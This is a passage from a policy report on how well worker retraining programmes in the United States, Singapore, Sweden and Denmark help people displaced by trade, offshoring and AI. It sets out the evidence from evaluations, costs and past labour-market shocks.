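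Hyman's comparison is more convincing because who got help depended heavily on luck. But both studies could be right if training loses money over four years and breaks even over ten. In that case, it might suit a 42-year-old accountant but not a 60-year-old one, who would probably retire before it broke even.

The programme missed most of the people it was meant for. Imports from China may have eliminated as many as two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. Between 2004 and 2006 the programme covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. Leibenluft partly blames officials' worries about helping the wrong people. In the programme's first six years, they approved no applications. A fund reserved for people displaced by AI would also struggle to decide who qualifies, since a company that buys accounting software and lays off accountants in a bad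 year can plausibly blame either the software or the economy.

Another part of the programme, wage insurance, paid people to take a job instead of a course. Workers over 50 who accepted lower pay could get up to $10,000 towards the difference. Hyman and two other economists compared workers just above and just below the age limit, and Leibenluft reports that wage insurance raised the chance of being in work by 8% to 17% over the next two years. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the government got back more than it spent. Wage insurance avoids lock-in because it rewards people for finding work quickly, but it doesn't help people who can't find a job.

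### Training for jobs that employers are trying to fill

The best results come from small American programmes that train people for one industry, such as IT, healthcare or manufacturing. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants in total. In the year after training, applicants who won a place by lottery earned 14% to 38% more than those who did not. Three of the evaluations followed people for five to eleven years and still found gains of 12% to 34%.

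The programmes screened applicants with reading and maths tests, interviews and, in some cases, drug tests. The lottery took place only among those who passed, so the screening doesn't explain why the winners did better than the losers. But the gains apply to motivated people who could cope with the course, so a ministry that offered the same course to everyone should expect smaller ones.

The programmes also asked local employers which jobs were hard to fill, trained people for a certificate those employers recognised, and then helped them find a job. In the WorkAdvance trial, which covered four of the programmes, this approach more than doubled the share of people working in the target industry two years later. Most of the extra earnings came from better-paid jobs rather than from more people working. Two sites switched from placing people quickly to training them first, and the results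 suggest that the training itself mattered.

In federal training, by contrast, jobseekers with a voucher choose from more than 75,000 programmes without comparable figures on how well they perform (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026, *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*). Firms are also reluctant to pay for certificates that their competitors recognise, because those competitors may poach the workers who hold them. The sector programmes therefore paid for certificates that the market undersupplied.

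The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership in Milwaukee, one of the eight, is an association of employers and unions, much like what Swedes would call a bipartite body. It developed courses of two to eight weeks when particular employers asked for them. All three programmes in its trial raised earnings by 27% to 35% in the second year. Community organisations ran the other two, so the trial is better evidence for involving employers than for involving unions.

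An accountant may not gain as much. Most participants had low incomes and no degree, and the programmes got them into industries that seldom hired people like them. An accountant already works in a fairly well-paid profession. The approach also depends on picking an occupation that will still need people. One programme in Boston trained people for clerical work in medical offices, which was sensible in 2003 but would be risky now.

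### Trainees whose old jobs are exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) studied people who took federally funded training between 2012 and 2023. It ranked occupations by how much of the work machine learning could do and classed the upper half as exposed. It matched 108,215 spells of training to similar jobseekers who got only job-search help. Each pair had worked in the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure, and had left the programme in the same year.

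In the nine months after the course, trainees from exposed occupations earned about $1,470 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with, a gain of about 14%. That gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed occupations. Trainees aiming for an exposed occupation gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29% less than the average for all trainees from exposed occupations.

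Hyman and colleagues interpret the difference as a penalty for people who deepen their AI skills. Their measure doesn't quite show this, because it captures how much of a job AI could do but not whether people in that job use AI. Office clerks, cashiers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed workers in the data, so someone who trained as an office clerk would count as having moved into AI-intensive work. A safer reading is that training paid less when it was for work that AI might take over, even before AI had taken over much of that work.

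The newer version of *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* extends the data to 2024. Trainees from exposed occupations gained about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from moves into less exposed occupations, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI.

In this study, caseworkers rather than a lottery decided who could train, although trainees and their matches had similar earnings beforehand. The results cover only the nine months after training and only people who were employed throughout the quarters studied, though dropping the employment requirement barely changes the estimate. Trainees had earned an average of about $40,000 a year in 2010 prices, so few of them can have been established professionals.

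A bigger problem is that the gains are concentrated in years when employers were struggling to hire. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to hire people they would normally turn down. If so, training would bring smaller gains just when fast automation sent the most people to courses. Card and colleagues, however, had found that programmes do somewhat better in recessions, particularly short ones. Neither finding comes from an economy where one group of occupations was in permanent decline while the rest did well.

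Jacobs and Canedy reached a much less favorable conclusion about the same federal system. They used more than 23 million records from 2017 to 2023, covering everyone who got more than self-service help. About 27% of participants with usable records returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. They scored each person from −1 to 1 based on changes in their pay and in how routine their work was. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. Apprentices did best, but only about 2% of the training involved an apprenticeship.

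The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Most of the trainees Hyman and colleagues followed changed occupation. Only about 5% of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's data got any training, so the rest mostly got help finding a job, which tends to lead people back to work they know.

Jacobs and Canedy had no comparison group and could score only people who found work, which probably makes the programme look better than it was. Their measure of routine work also suits the computerisation of earlier decades better than AI. For example, it would count a cashier's move into writing marketing copy as a success, even though AI can write copy too.

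Professionals may need less help than the people in these studies. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* rates occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are poorly placed to cope. That advantage would shrink if everyone in an occupation lost their jobs at once.

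### Jobs that somebody else would have got

Card and colleagues point to one notable study that did measure the effect on people outside the programme, a French experiment by Bruno Crépon and colleagues that offered job placement help to young, educated jobseekers. The researchers varied the share of jobseekers offered help in each area, so they could see what happened to those left out. Jobseekers with the offer were more likely to have a stable job after eight months, but the gain soon faded and came partly at the expense of those without it. The harm was greatest where jobs were scarce and jobseekers competed mainly with other educated workers, the position laid-off accountants would be in if automation were fast.

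Böhlmark (2026), in *Insatser som leder till jobb?*, a review for the Swedish public employment service, describes a similar effect. Jobseekers who meet an adviser more often apply sooner for suitable jobs, which can keep people without that help unemployed for longer. Training seems to harm other jobseekers less, especially when it prepares people for occupations that are short of staff, because fewer applicants compete for those jobs.

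In the American trial, staff help worked better than training, but the trial couldn't show how much of the benefit came at other jobseekers' expense. A nursing course may help the average participant less than a good adviser does, yet raise total employment more, because its graduates fill jobs that would otherwise have stayed empty.

Few studies report costs, but a rough estimate is possible. At the median long-run effect of 4.9 percentage points, about 20 people have to train for one more to be in work. If a course costs S$6,000, that is about S$120,000 for each extra person in work. The cost doubles if half of those jobs would otherwise have gone to somebody else. This estimate leaves out higher pay for trainees who would have found work anyway, which makes training look worse than it is, and pay lost during the course, which makes it look better.

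### What carries over to small states

Training is almost certainly slow to show results in small states too, since Denmark and Sweden account for 181 of the 857 estimates that Card and colleagues collected, more than three times as many as the United States.

Gains as large as the American ones are harder to expect in Sweden and Denmark. Laid-off professionals in Sweden already get an adviser from TRR, which is better help than most Americans get, and a new programme would have to improve on it. Denmark's small pay differences also limit the gain from moving to a better-paid industry.

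Some of the workers in Hyman's study of trade displacement moved to places with better prospects. Workers in Singapore would have to leave the country to do the same, because a decline in accountancy there would affect the whole city at once. Trainees in a small labour market are also more likely to compete for the same few openings, so retraining could harm non-participants more than it does in France or the United States.

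It would also be harder to measure, because the French experiment needed many separate local labour markets and Singapore has only one. *Evaluating active labour market policies using randomised control trials* (Vikström, 2026) includes such wider effects among the issues Nordic researchers face when analysing trials. Singapore could partly measure them by randomly varying the number of training places between occupations and tracking everyone who applied for jobs in those occupations.

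## What the programmes of Singapore, Denmark and Sweden achieved

International averages are only a rough guide to how a laid-off accountant would fare in Singapore, Denmark or Sweden. Economists have evaluated programmes in all three countries, nearly always by comparing participants with similar non-participants in the same country.

Comparing participants with non-participants can show whether a programme helped its participants, but not whether a tripartite system does better than a market, because both groups live under the same system. An accountant in Singapore who looked for work without the conversion programme could still take subsidised courses and use the union federation's job services. Testing whole systems requires comparing countries, and the seven-country study of job losses was inconclusive because Austria, despite its strong social partnership, did much worse than France.

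### Singapore: a new job with training attached

The main evidence on place-and-train is the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Impact Evaluation of Workforce Singapore's Place-and-Train Career Conversion Programme*. It was written by two economists from the Ministry of Manpower, which is responsible for the programme. They studied about 17,900 people who started a new job under the programme between 2017 and 2022. They matched each year's participants with non-participants of the same sex and similar age who had worked in the same sector for similar pay, and compared how the two groups' pay changed afterwards. Pay in both groups had moved in parallel before participants joined.

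Participants earned 2.5% more than the comparison group in the year they started, and 5.8% to 6.5% more in each of the next four years. Most courses lasted less than a year, so employers passing on the subsidy can't fully explain the later gains.

To measure who stayed in work, the economists used a different comparison group: people who had started a new job at about the same time without the scheme. After two years, 90.3% of participants were in work, against 86.6% of the comparison group. The gap averaged 3.9 percentage points from 3 to 24 months.

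Both results are probably somewhat too favourable. The estimates leave out participants who spent less than three months with their new employer, because courses usually last longer than that. Some of these participants must have left because the placement failed. The employment gap peaked at 4.7 points around the sixth month and narrowed to 3.7 points after two years, which is consistent with part of it coming from this exclusion. Employers also chose the participants, and may have picked people who did better in interviews than others of the same age, sector and pay history.

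The gains were larger for people in non-professional jobs (7.0%) than for PMETs (5.0%), and larger for people aged 40 and over (8.8%) than for younger people (5.7%). Our 42-year-old accountant is in the occupational group that gained less but the age group that gained more. The economists think older workers did better because the higher subsidy persuaded firms to take people out of jobs with poor prospects.

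That subsidy is expensive. If the accountant's new job pays S$6,000 a month and the state covers 90% of it for six months, the state spends S$32,400. An 8.8% gain is worth about S$5,800 a year to the accountant, so the extra pay takes five and a half years to match the subsidy. With the 5.0% gain that PMETs got on average, it takes more than nine years. Participants also spend more time in work, and part of the subsidy pays for real training, so the scheme may still be worthwhile. But any net benefit is small enough for deadweight to matter, and the evaluation provides no evidence on how many employers would have hired the same person without the money.

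In August 2026 Hamid Razak, a Singaporean member of parliament, asked whether the government tracked mid-career workers who finished subsidised training and then moved into lower-paid or entry-level jobs. The Ministry of Manpower replied in its *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026) that about seven in ten conversion participants earned more than their last salary, and about nine in ten stayed employed for at least 24 months. It did not say how much pay, if any, the other three in ten had lost, so people outside the ministry cannot tell how many participants ended up in comparable work.

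Nine in ten participants stayed in work, only slightly more than the 87% of the comparison group who did. The ministry also reported that about half the people on the SkillsFuture Career Transition Programme, which trains people before they have an employer, found work within six months of finishing, roughly the same share as among retrenched workers in general. The trainees may have had worse prospects to begin with, but without a comparison group the figure is no evidence that the courses helped.

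### Singapore: courses on their own

Most training in Singapore doesn't come with a new job. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Returns to Singapore Workforce Skills Qualifications (WSQ) Training* covers the national system of vocational certificates, in which people can take a single short module or enough modules for a full qualification. It compares people who trained between 2011 and 2014 with people who took the same sort of course two years later, to avoid comparing keen trainees with people who had no interest in training.

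The design is clever but has one weakness. The economists measured pay in the year after the first group trained, which was also the year before the second group trained. People often sign up for a course because their work is going badly, so the second group's pay may have been unusually low that year.

Chia, Ang and Lee work for the Institute for Adult Learning, a Singaporean research and training body. Their *Drivers of Skills Accumulation in Singapore* (2025) uses survey data on 2,004 people who answered the same questions in 2017 and 2021. Following the same people over time removes the effect of anything about them that doesn't change, such as ability or ambition.

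| Type of training | Comparison | Effect on pay |
|---|---|---|
| Short module, 2011–2014 | People who took one two years later | +0.8% a year later |
| Full qualification, 2011–2014 | People who earned one two years later | +5.8% a year later |
| Conversion to a new job, 2017–2022 | Similar people outside the scheme | +2.5% at first, then +5.8% to +6.5% |
| Any structured training, 2017–2021 | The same people over time | +0.1% to +0.4%, too small to distinguish from zero |

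The last row is mostly compatible with the others, though it appears to contradict them. Structured training in the survey includes any organised course, and most of these are probably closer to a short module than to a full qualification. Chia and colleagues also held constant the qualifications and tasks that each person's job required. If a course gets an accountant into a more demanding job with higher pay, the rise is therefore attributed to the job and not the course. They found that training doesn't raise pay for someone whose job stays much the same, which is a good reason to be sceptical of short AI courses as protection against a layoff.

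Researchers found that training made workers feel more secure in their jobs and more positive about their prospects. The gains were mainly among workers without a diploma, who were also the least likely to train. People with a degree saw little change in either.

Firms seem to gain more than workers do. *Firm-Level Returns to Employer-Sponsored Training* (2021), an article in the Economic Survey of Singapore, followed 88,600 firms from 2010 to 2018. When a firm sent an extra 10% of its local staff on subsidised courses, its revenue was 0.7% higher over four years, its local workforce was 0.5% larger, and its output per worker was 2.2% higher over two years. The results were clear only for small and medium-sized firms, partly because the sample had few large ones.

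Training alone is unlikely to explain the productivity figure. If training a tenth of the staff raises output per worker by 2.2%, each trained person must be producing about 22% more, yet short modules raised pay by less than 1%. The estimate probably includes the effects of new equipment or reorganisation that firms introduce when they send people on courses. A less likely explanation is that firms keep most of the gain from training.

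Firms that trained staff also kept slightly more of their local employees, by 0.6 percentage points in the year of training. This is weak evidence against the argument that a levy is needed because other firms poach trained workers.

### Sweden: coaching before the job ends

The results of Sweden's job security councils appear to be among the best in Europe. *The Swedish Job Security Councils*, a case study by TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, reports that TRR, one of the councils, found new jobs for 88% of laid-off workers in 2016.

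*Early counselling of displaced workers* (Andersson 2018) was the first study to estimate the causal effects of such a council. It examined TSL, which employers and the LO unions set up in 2004 for manual workers in private companies. Laid-off workers could use TSL only if they had worked for affiliated employers for at least twelve consecutive months. Those just short of twelve months usually couldn't get a coach but were otherwise much like those just over it, so the study used a regression discontinuity design to compare the two groups. It covered about 2,450 people who lost their jobs in layoffs of five or more between 2006 and 2012.

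The coaching had no detectable effect on whether people became unemployed, how long they were unemployed or how much they earned over the next two years. Starting earlier made no difference either. The coaching did seem to lead to longer-lasting jobs. The chance that the next job lasted at least 18 months was 42 percentage points higher, although the margin of error puts the increase anywhere from about 13 to 72 points.

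The effect is surprisingly large, given that the median participant met the coach three times. Workers with over twelve months' service also seem to have had longer notice, which might have given them time to choose better. Andersson checked this by looking for a similar jump at 24 months' service, where workers gain no new right to coaching, and found none.

The councils' figures and Andersson's can both be right, because 93% of the people in her sample found a new job before the study ended, whether or not they had a coach. A placement rate includes everyone who found work after using the council, even those who would have found it anyway. TSL judged its coaching companies partly on whether 70% of participants had a job within a year, and a company could meet that target in a strong job market with people who hardly needed coaching.

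TRR might still help our accountant despite Andersson's result. The people near the twelve-month line were 32 years old on average and had looked for a job recently, whereas the accountant has not looked for one in eight years. Many of them lost their jobs in the financial crisis, when the coaches were overloaded. Andersson also couldn't rule out a moderate effect, because her margin of error runs from seven weeks less unemployment to nearly fourteen weeks more. She thinks the true average effect on finding work may be better than the one she measured.

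She also found that coached workers were about 21 percentage points less likely to go into higher education in the second year after the layoff. That may be sensible when similar jobs are available, but it would be worse advice for people whose occupation is disappearing.

About 37,000 people a year started the support that the 2022 reform extended to nearly all workers, according to Kammarkollegiet's official follow-up, *Uppföljning och analys av det grundläggande omställnings- och kompetensstödet* (2026), which combines figures from most of the councils. Those who lost their jobs through redundancy typically began it two to three months before their last day at work.

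Kammarkollegiet's data come close to the two-year test of absorption. Of the redundant workers who started receiving support in 2023, 51% had not been unemployed by June 2025. Another 38% had been unemployed but had found work or begun studying. The remaining 11% had been unemployed and had done neither. That is a good result, but some people in the 51% had retired or fallen ill, and the figures don't include pay.

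There is no comparison group, so the results can't all be attributed to the councils. People were most likely to leave the support in the first two weeks, and Kammarkollegiet suggests that some of them would have managed without it.

### The Swedish study grant

The 2022 reform also created the transition study grant (*omställningsstudiestöd*), which lets people in mid-career go back to college on most of their salary. *Vilka får omställningsstudiestödet?* (Fredriksson and Seim, 2024) describes the rules and analyses the first two application rounds, from autumn 2022 and spring 2023.

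Applicants must be between 27 and 62 and have worked for at least 8 of the past 14 years and 12 of the past 24 months. The state pays 80% of previous salary, up to SEK 21,300 a month, more than five times the ordinary student grant. People under 40 can receive it for at most a year of full-time study. Under the main private-sector agreements, a top-up brings the total to 80% of salary up to about SEK 32,500 a month, plus 65% of the part between that level and about SEK 66,500. An accountant earning SEK 45,000 a month would get about SEK 34,000 a month to study, compared with at most SEK 27,200 in unemployment insurance.

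Most of the people who received this grant were not those who needed it most. Fredriksson and Seim studied applicants aged 30 to 55 with a steady income, 29% of whom received the grant. Each additional year of education raised an applicant's chance by 2.6 percentage points. People with a higher risk of unemployment were more likely to apply but less likely to succeed. An applicant whose predicted risk was five points higher had a twelve-point lower chance of receiving the grant.

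Two features of the process contributed to this. CSN, the government agency for student finance, handled applications in the order they arrived, and highly educated people applied first. CSN also had to ask the applicant's job security council whether the course would improve their prospects, but the council didn't have to answer. Only about a third of new applications in the second round had a statement from a council. These applications were 68 percentage points more likely to succeed and came disproportionately from people at low risk of unemployment. So the part of the process that employers and unions controlled made the targeting worse, though Fredriksson and Seim could see only whether a statement existed, not what it said.

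People in the occupations most exposed to AI were less likely to apply than those in the least exposed. The first round opened two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the second four months after, so few workers in the most exposed occupations may have felt threatened yet. The pattern may have changed since.

Fredriksson and Seim also compared applicants who got the grant with those who didn't. Both groups stopped earning at similar rates when courses began, and they conclude that most recipients would have studied anyway, which would make nearly all of the spending deadweight.

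That conclusion depends on when applicants heard back, and many heard very late. For *Omställningsstudiestödet*, Hjortsberg (2025) interviewed 27 people at CSN, the councils, the unions, the employers' organisations and universities. They blamed the delays on a short preparation period, missing IT systems, complicated rules and many applications from people who didn't qualify. CSN spent only SEK 625 million of the SEK 1,360 million in the 2023 budget, mainly because it was so slow to decide on applications.

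Hjortsberg expected CSN to be able to give decisions before courses began only from 2025. In the earnings data, someone who started a course in September hoping for a grant and was refused in November can't be told apart from someone who never needed the money. The grant may therefore change more people's plans once they get decisions before their courses start. Fredriksson and Seim found that applications were very sensitive to the size of the grant, and that a 10% smaller grant would reduce them by about 19%.

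CSN also disagreed with employers and unions about what the grant was for. The law says that the course should strengthen the person's position in the labour market. CSN took this to mean an improvement on the applicant's present position, so a well-paid accountant who wanted to become a preschool teacher might not qualify. Employers and unions, who had negotiated the scheme, replied that workers should choose for themselves. According to Hjortsberg, they saw the grant as a decentralised "market system" and not as traditional labour market policy.

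Fredriksson and Seim would prefer larger student loans for older people, or a grant only for workers who have received notice of a layoff. They point out that the reform that introduced the grant also made it easier for employers to depart from the seniority rules, which hurt laid-off workers. Limiting the grant to them would suit the accountant in our example, but it would exclude people who want to leave a threatened occupation before the layoffs start, which is when Singapore's ministers say help should begin.

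### Denmark: courses after a layoff

Earlier Danish evaluations found that classroom training did little or nothing for the unemployed. Humlum, Munch and Rasmussen (2025), in *What Works for the Unemployed?*, argue that those evaluations compared people with different job prospects. Jobseekers with a job offer on the way seldom start a course, so those who do have worse prospects than their records suggest.

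They got round this by using the way many Danish job centres assign caseworkers. The centres assign jobseekers by the day of the month on which they were born, and some caseworkers send far more people on courses than others. Two similar jobseekers, one born on the 3rd and the other on the 23rd, could therefore have quite different chances of training because they had different caseworkers.

Measured this way, classroom training raised employment by 29% two years after the job loss. When Humlum and colleagues compared trainees with non-trainees who had similar records, the same courses appeared to do harm. The Singaporean evaluation also relied on similar records, so it may also be biased. It probably overstates the benefit of training, because employers in Singapore pick the people they want, while in Denmark the people with the best prospects tend to avoid courses.

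In an earlier Danish trial, much of the benefit of activation appeared to come from the prospect of compulsory activity, which made people find work sooner. Humlum and colleagues saw this effect too, but most of the gain after two years came from people who had finished a course. Skills courses helped people change occupation, while job-search courses helped them return to their old one. Classroom training lasted only 52 days on average.

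The gains went mainly to people whose old occupations were exposed to offshoring because firms could move the work abroad. Two years later, courses had barely raised the working hours of jobless people from low-risk occupations, such as nurses and firefighters, according to Chicago Booth's *How Should We Help Workers Exposed to Offshoring?*. The researchers suggest reserving classroom training for the exposed group, which would cost less and raise employment more. Denmark's 2025 reform cuts spending on courses without distinguishing between the two groups.

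Offshoring is a fairly close parallel to cognitive automation, since in both cases a firm finds a cheaper way to get the same work done. But other Danish occupations were still hiring during the offshoring, and the study measures what happened to the trainees but not to the people who competed with them for jobs.

The largest gains from retraining in any of the three countries came from degrees, which take much longer than a course. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) studied Danes who could no longer do physical work after an accident. It compared workers whose vocational qualifications gave them direct entry to a related degree with workers whose qualifications did not. For example, an injured carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while an injured landscape gardener would first have to finish high school.

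Injured workers who retrained moved into full-time work and earned 25% more than before their accident, while similar workers without access to a degree mostly ended up on disability benefits. The state recovered four times what it spent on retraining subsidies through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue. According to Humlum and Plato's *Reskilling and Resilience*, retraining also prevented about one case of depression for every three injured workers, and the benefit to their partners was just as large.

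Only about 13% of injured workers enrolled in any degree within ten years, according to an earlier version of the paper (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023). About half of those aged 20 to 25 enrolled, but only 6% of those aged 40 to 50 did, although roughly a third of that older group would have gained from it. Workers over 50 didn't retrain at all. Our accountant is at an age when people seldom go back to university, even if they would gain from it.

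The degrees that injured workers take in Denmark last three to four years, at least a year longer than Danish unemployment benefit. "These programs are not short or cheap," Humlum told the American Economic Association. Denmark could offer them because university is free and injured workers get an income while they study, and neither of these depends on a joint body of employers and unions.

The return was also large partly because these workers were injured. Without a degree, many of them would have drawn disability benefits until they retired, whereas most laid-off accountants would find some kind of job, so the state would save less by retraining them. The injured workers also moved from physical to cognitive work, but accountants displaced by AI would need to find a desk job that it had not reached, or move into care or a skilled trade, where a bachelor's degree may add much less to their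 pay.

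## How these institutions fared in earlier shocks

The evaluations of Danish, Swedish and Singaporean programmes mostly cover years in which a modest number of people trained and many employers were hiring. If two hundred logistics companies laid off their accountants in the same year, the programmes would have to advise, teach and fund far more people at once. Small states have faced similar surges before, for reasons other than AI.

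### Sweden doubles its training places

After a crash in property and banking, Swedish unemployment rose from 1.5% in 1990 to just above 8% in 1993. The rate including people on labour market programmes rose from just under 3% to 13%, according to Forslund and Krueger's *Did Active Labour Market Policies Help Sweden Rebound from the Depression* (2008).

Sweden looked better prepared for a shock than almost any other country. Two trade union economists, Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, had devised the principles of its labour market policy around 1950. They wanted to retrain workers from declining industries and move them to industries short of staff. In the late 1980s Sweden spent more on such programmes, relative to its economy, than any other rich country. Employers and unions had seats on the board of the national labour market agency until the employers' confederation withdrew in the early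 1990s.

The Swedish government turned first to training and doubled the number of trainees in the second half of 1991. By 1994, labour market programmes of all kinds enrolled more than 5% of the labour force and cost more than 3% of GDP. In *Does active labour market policy work?*, Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2002) reviewed studies of Swedish training programmes and found that they usually helped participants in the early 1980s but seldom did in the 1990s.

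| When people trained | Trainees studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 2,000 | Higher income over the next two years |
| 1989–1991 | 9,000 | Lower income after one year, no difference after three |
| 1993–2000 | 665 | Found work faster after the course, but no gain once the time spent on it is counted |
| 1994–1999 | 1,387 | Less likely to be in work for up to 30 months, then no difference |

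A few studies of the late 1990s found gains from training, although Calmfors and colleagues doubt that their comparison groups were sound. Good comparison groups are hard to find for the whole decade, because nearly everyone who was unemployed for long eventually joined some programme. The 1994–1999 study therefore compared people who started a course with people who kept looking for work and might start one later. It can show that training early was worse than waiting, but not that training was worse than no training.

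Forslund and Krueger suggest three reasons for the decline and say there is no hard evidence to choose between them. One is that training works best when it prepares people for jobs employers can't fill. A deep recession has few of those, and it is hard to know which occupations will be short of staff when it ends. Another is that the quality of training may have fallen, since a training centre can't double its intake in six months and find good teachers for all the new classes. An older Swedish study had already found that the average gain in hourly pay shrinks as more people train.

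The last reason is the benefit rules. Most people could draw unemployment benefit for 14 months, but joining a programme entitled them to a new period of benefit, much as in Denmark before 1994. Some people therefore enrolled to keep their income, and those who joined just before their benefit ran out did worst. The average unbroken time people had spent on benefits and programmes rose from about 400 days in 1994 to about 700 in 2000, though part of that rise appears only because the register began in 1991. Sweden abolished the renewal rule in 2000.

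Under fast automation, the main problem would be a shortage of vacancies. A government can't do much about that, though it can fix a benefit rule before the next shock.

Sweden also subsidised jobs. People hired with a subsidy did better afterwards than people who took courses, but at the expense of other workers. Most econometric studies found that for every 100 people in subsidised jobs, employers cut 60 to 70 ordinary jobs. Surveys of employers and participants put the figure at 15 to 40. Training displaced hardly any ordinary jobs. Singapore's place-and-train programme is more like a subsidised job than a course, so its good results for participants may not hold if the programme expands a lot.

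Swit, an IT training scheme set up in 1998 by the Swedish government and the Confederation of Swedish Industries, is good evidence for involving employers. Six months after finishing, its 4,000 trainees were more likely to have an ordinary job than 7,000 people who had taken similar IT courses from the usual providers. But by then the economy was growing and IT companies were short of staff.

Calmfors and colleagues concluded that governments should keep training programmes fairly small in a deep recession. This advice is awkward for a government facing fast automation, because it means retraining a smaller share of the people who lose their jobs just when job losses are highest. Forslund and Krueger think Sweden's programmes mainly cushioned the loss of income and did little to reduce unemployment. Swedish unemployment did fall in the late 1990s, but never below about 4%, twice the level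 of earlier booms. Sweden failed the two-year test of absorption despite the largest retraining effort that any of these countries has made.

### Paying out quickly in Singapore

When the pandemic closed businesses in 2020, Singapore created job and training openings faster than it could fill them. In May the government announced SGUnited Jobs and Skills, a S$2 billion package of jobs, traineeships and courses. By the end of August the package had 117,500 openings and had filled 33,100 of them, Malay Mail (2020) reported. The Ministry of Manpower blamed mismatches in skills and expectations. The ministry's *Labour Force in Singapore Advance Release 2021* reported that the package had placed more than 146,000 people by September 2021.

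The package included traineeships for recent graduates, and close to 90% of the trainees had regular jobs within six months of finishing. Trainees with degrees earned a median of almost S$3,400 a month, compared with S$3,700 for graduates in general, although the ministry warned in its *Combined Oral Answers to PQs on Graduate Employment* (2025) that the two groups differed.

People like our 42-year-old accountant could join the SGUnited Mid-Career Pathways Programme, which paid them up to S$3,000 a month while they worked at a host company. The state covered 80% of this (Workforce Singapore, 2020). More than 7,200 people had taken a placement by January 2022. Tan See Leng told parliament that about seven in ten of the earlier participants aged 40 and over found work afterwards, and that about half of those earned more than before (*Wage Increases for Workers Who Attended Workforce Singapore-Supported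 Programmes*, 2022). So only about 35 in every 100 of them moved into better-paid work. Some of the others may have matched their old pay, but the figures don't show how many.

Another 26,000 people took full-time courses. About 64% of those under 40 and 56% of those 40 and over had a job within six months, according to *SkillsFuture Training* (2022), from Singapore's Ministry of Education. None of these results has a comparison group, and employers were very short of staff by the time many participants were looking for work. In March 2022 there were 2.4 vacancies for every unemployed person, the highest ratio since 1998.

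The largest scheme, the Jobs Growth Incentive, subsidised more than 400,000 hires of local workers between September 2020 and May 2021. Even in a normal nine months, employers might hire roughly 500,000 people, based on the monthly recruitment rate of 2.5% in the ministry's *Labour Market Report First Quarter 2022* and a resident workforce of about 2.3 million. Only firms whose local workforce had grown could claim, but many were growing again anyway, so a large share of the subsidised hires would probably have happened without the scheme.

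Foreign workers also bore much of the shock. Singapore had 211,500 fewer of them at the end of 2021 than two years before, a drop of 18%, according to the ministry's *Labour Market Report 2021*. By March 2022, employment among citizens and permanent residents was 3.9% higher than before the pandemic. Border closures caused part of the drop in foreign workers. Most of it was among holders of permits for lower-paid work in industries such as construction, so a similar drop would not open up many jobs for laid-off accountants.

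A fraud against Singapore's training grants showed that a system designed to pay out easily is also easy to cheat. Between April and October 2017, a criminal syndicate registered nine dormant companies, six as employers and three as training providers, and claimed grants for training 25,141 staff. No courses took place, and none of the supposed trainees worked for the companies. SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency in charge, paid out about S$39.9 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Last Two Members Of Criminal Syndicate Convicted* (2023). The six employers claimed an average of more than 4,000 staff each, so a check against pension contributions should have exposed them immediately.

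The agency noticed the anomalies at the end of October, stopped the payments and introduced fraud detection software, according to its *Suspected Members of Criminal Syndicate Charged*. Ong Ye Kung, then the education minister, acknowledged in parliament that the agency's fraud detection had been weak, Vulcan Post reported. Another 4,400 people had falsely claimed more than S$2 million in course credits. In 2021, while pandemic training was under way, the agency took action against 93 training providers and companies.

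The syndicate did this in an ordinary year with low unemployment. In a crisis, fraudsters could hide among far more genuine claims, and ministers would press officials to pay quickly. Slow checks also harm applicants, as when Swedes who had applied for the transition study grant got decisions after their courses had started.

### Training rights that governments withdrew

Within fifteen months in 2024 and 2025, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria each abolished a scheme that paid individual workers to train. The schemes came under strain because they were expensive at a time when governments wanted to save money, not because of mass layoffs.

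The Dutch STAP budget, introduced in March 2022, gave almost anyone of working age up to €1,000 for a course. The Dutch government (2021) had expected about 125,000 people a year to use it. By mid-2023 the benefits agency, UWV, had approved more than 300,000 grants (UWV, 2023). At an average of roughly €900 each, they cost about €270 million. The money ran out in every application round, and UWV served people in order of arrival, which favoured those who were good with computers and free when the round opened.

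On 28 April 2023 the cabinet unexpectedly decided to end the scheme from January 2024 as part of spending cuts. Officials had been planning to replace the queue with a lottery and fund longer courses, but dropped both plans.

The final evaluation, *Evaluatie en monitoring STAP-regeling* (Buiskool, de Hek and colleagues, 2025), came more than two years later and compared people who received the grant with people whose applications the agency had rejected. After a year and a half, the recipients were no more likely to have a job, to have changed jobs or to earn more. The effects looked somewhat better after two and a half years, but the only clear one was that employees changed sector more often. About half the recipients said they would have trained anyway, and one in eight would have asked their employer to pay. Nearly half of the courses on offer lasted less than a week, and some of the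 popular ones looked like hobby courses.

The evaluation gives no reason to think the Netherlands lost much by ending STAP. The way it ended may have done more harm. Training companies had spent money on registering courses and changing their systems, and several told the evaluators they now doubted that the government was a reliable partner. They may be slower to expand next time.

Austria's scheme was far more generous per person. The *Bildungskarenz*, or education leave, let employees take up to a year off work to study while drawing an allowance at about the level of unemployment benefit. In 2021 an average of 14,000 people were on leave, twice as many as in 2010, at a cost of €295.7 million, according to *Weiterentwicklung der Bildungskarenz notwendig* (2023) by Austria's audit office, the Rechnungshof. That is about €21,000 for each person-year of leave. The Rechnungshof complained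 that the state required very little study in return. Costs later rose to about €650 million a year, according to The International's *Austria Finalizes New Training Leave Model From 2026* (2025).

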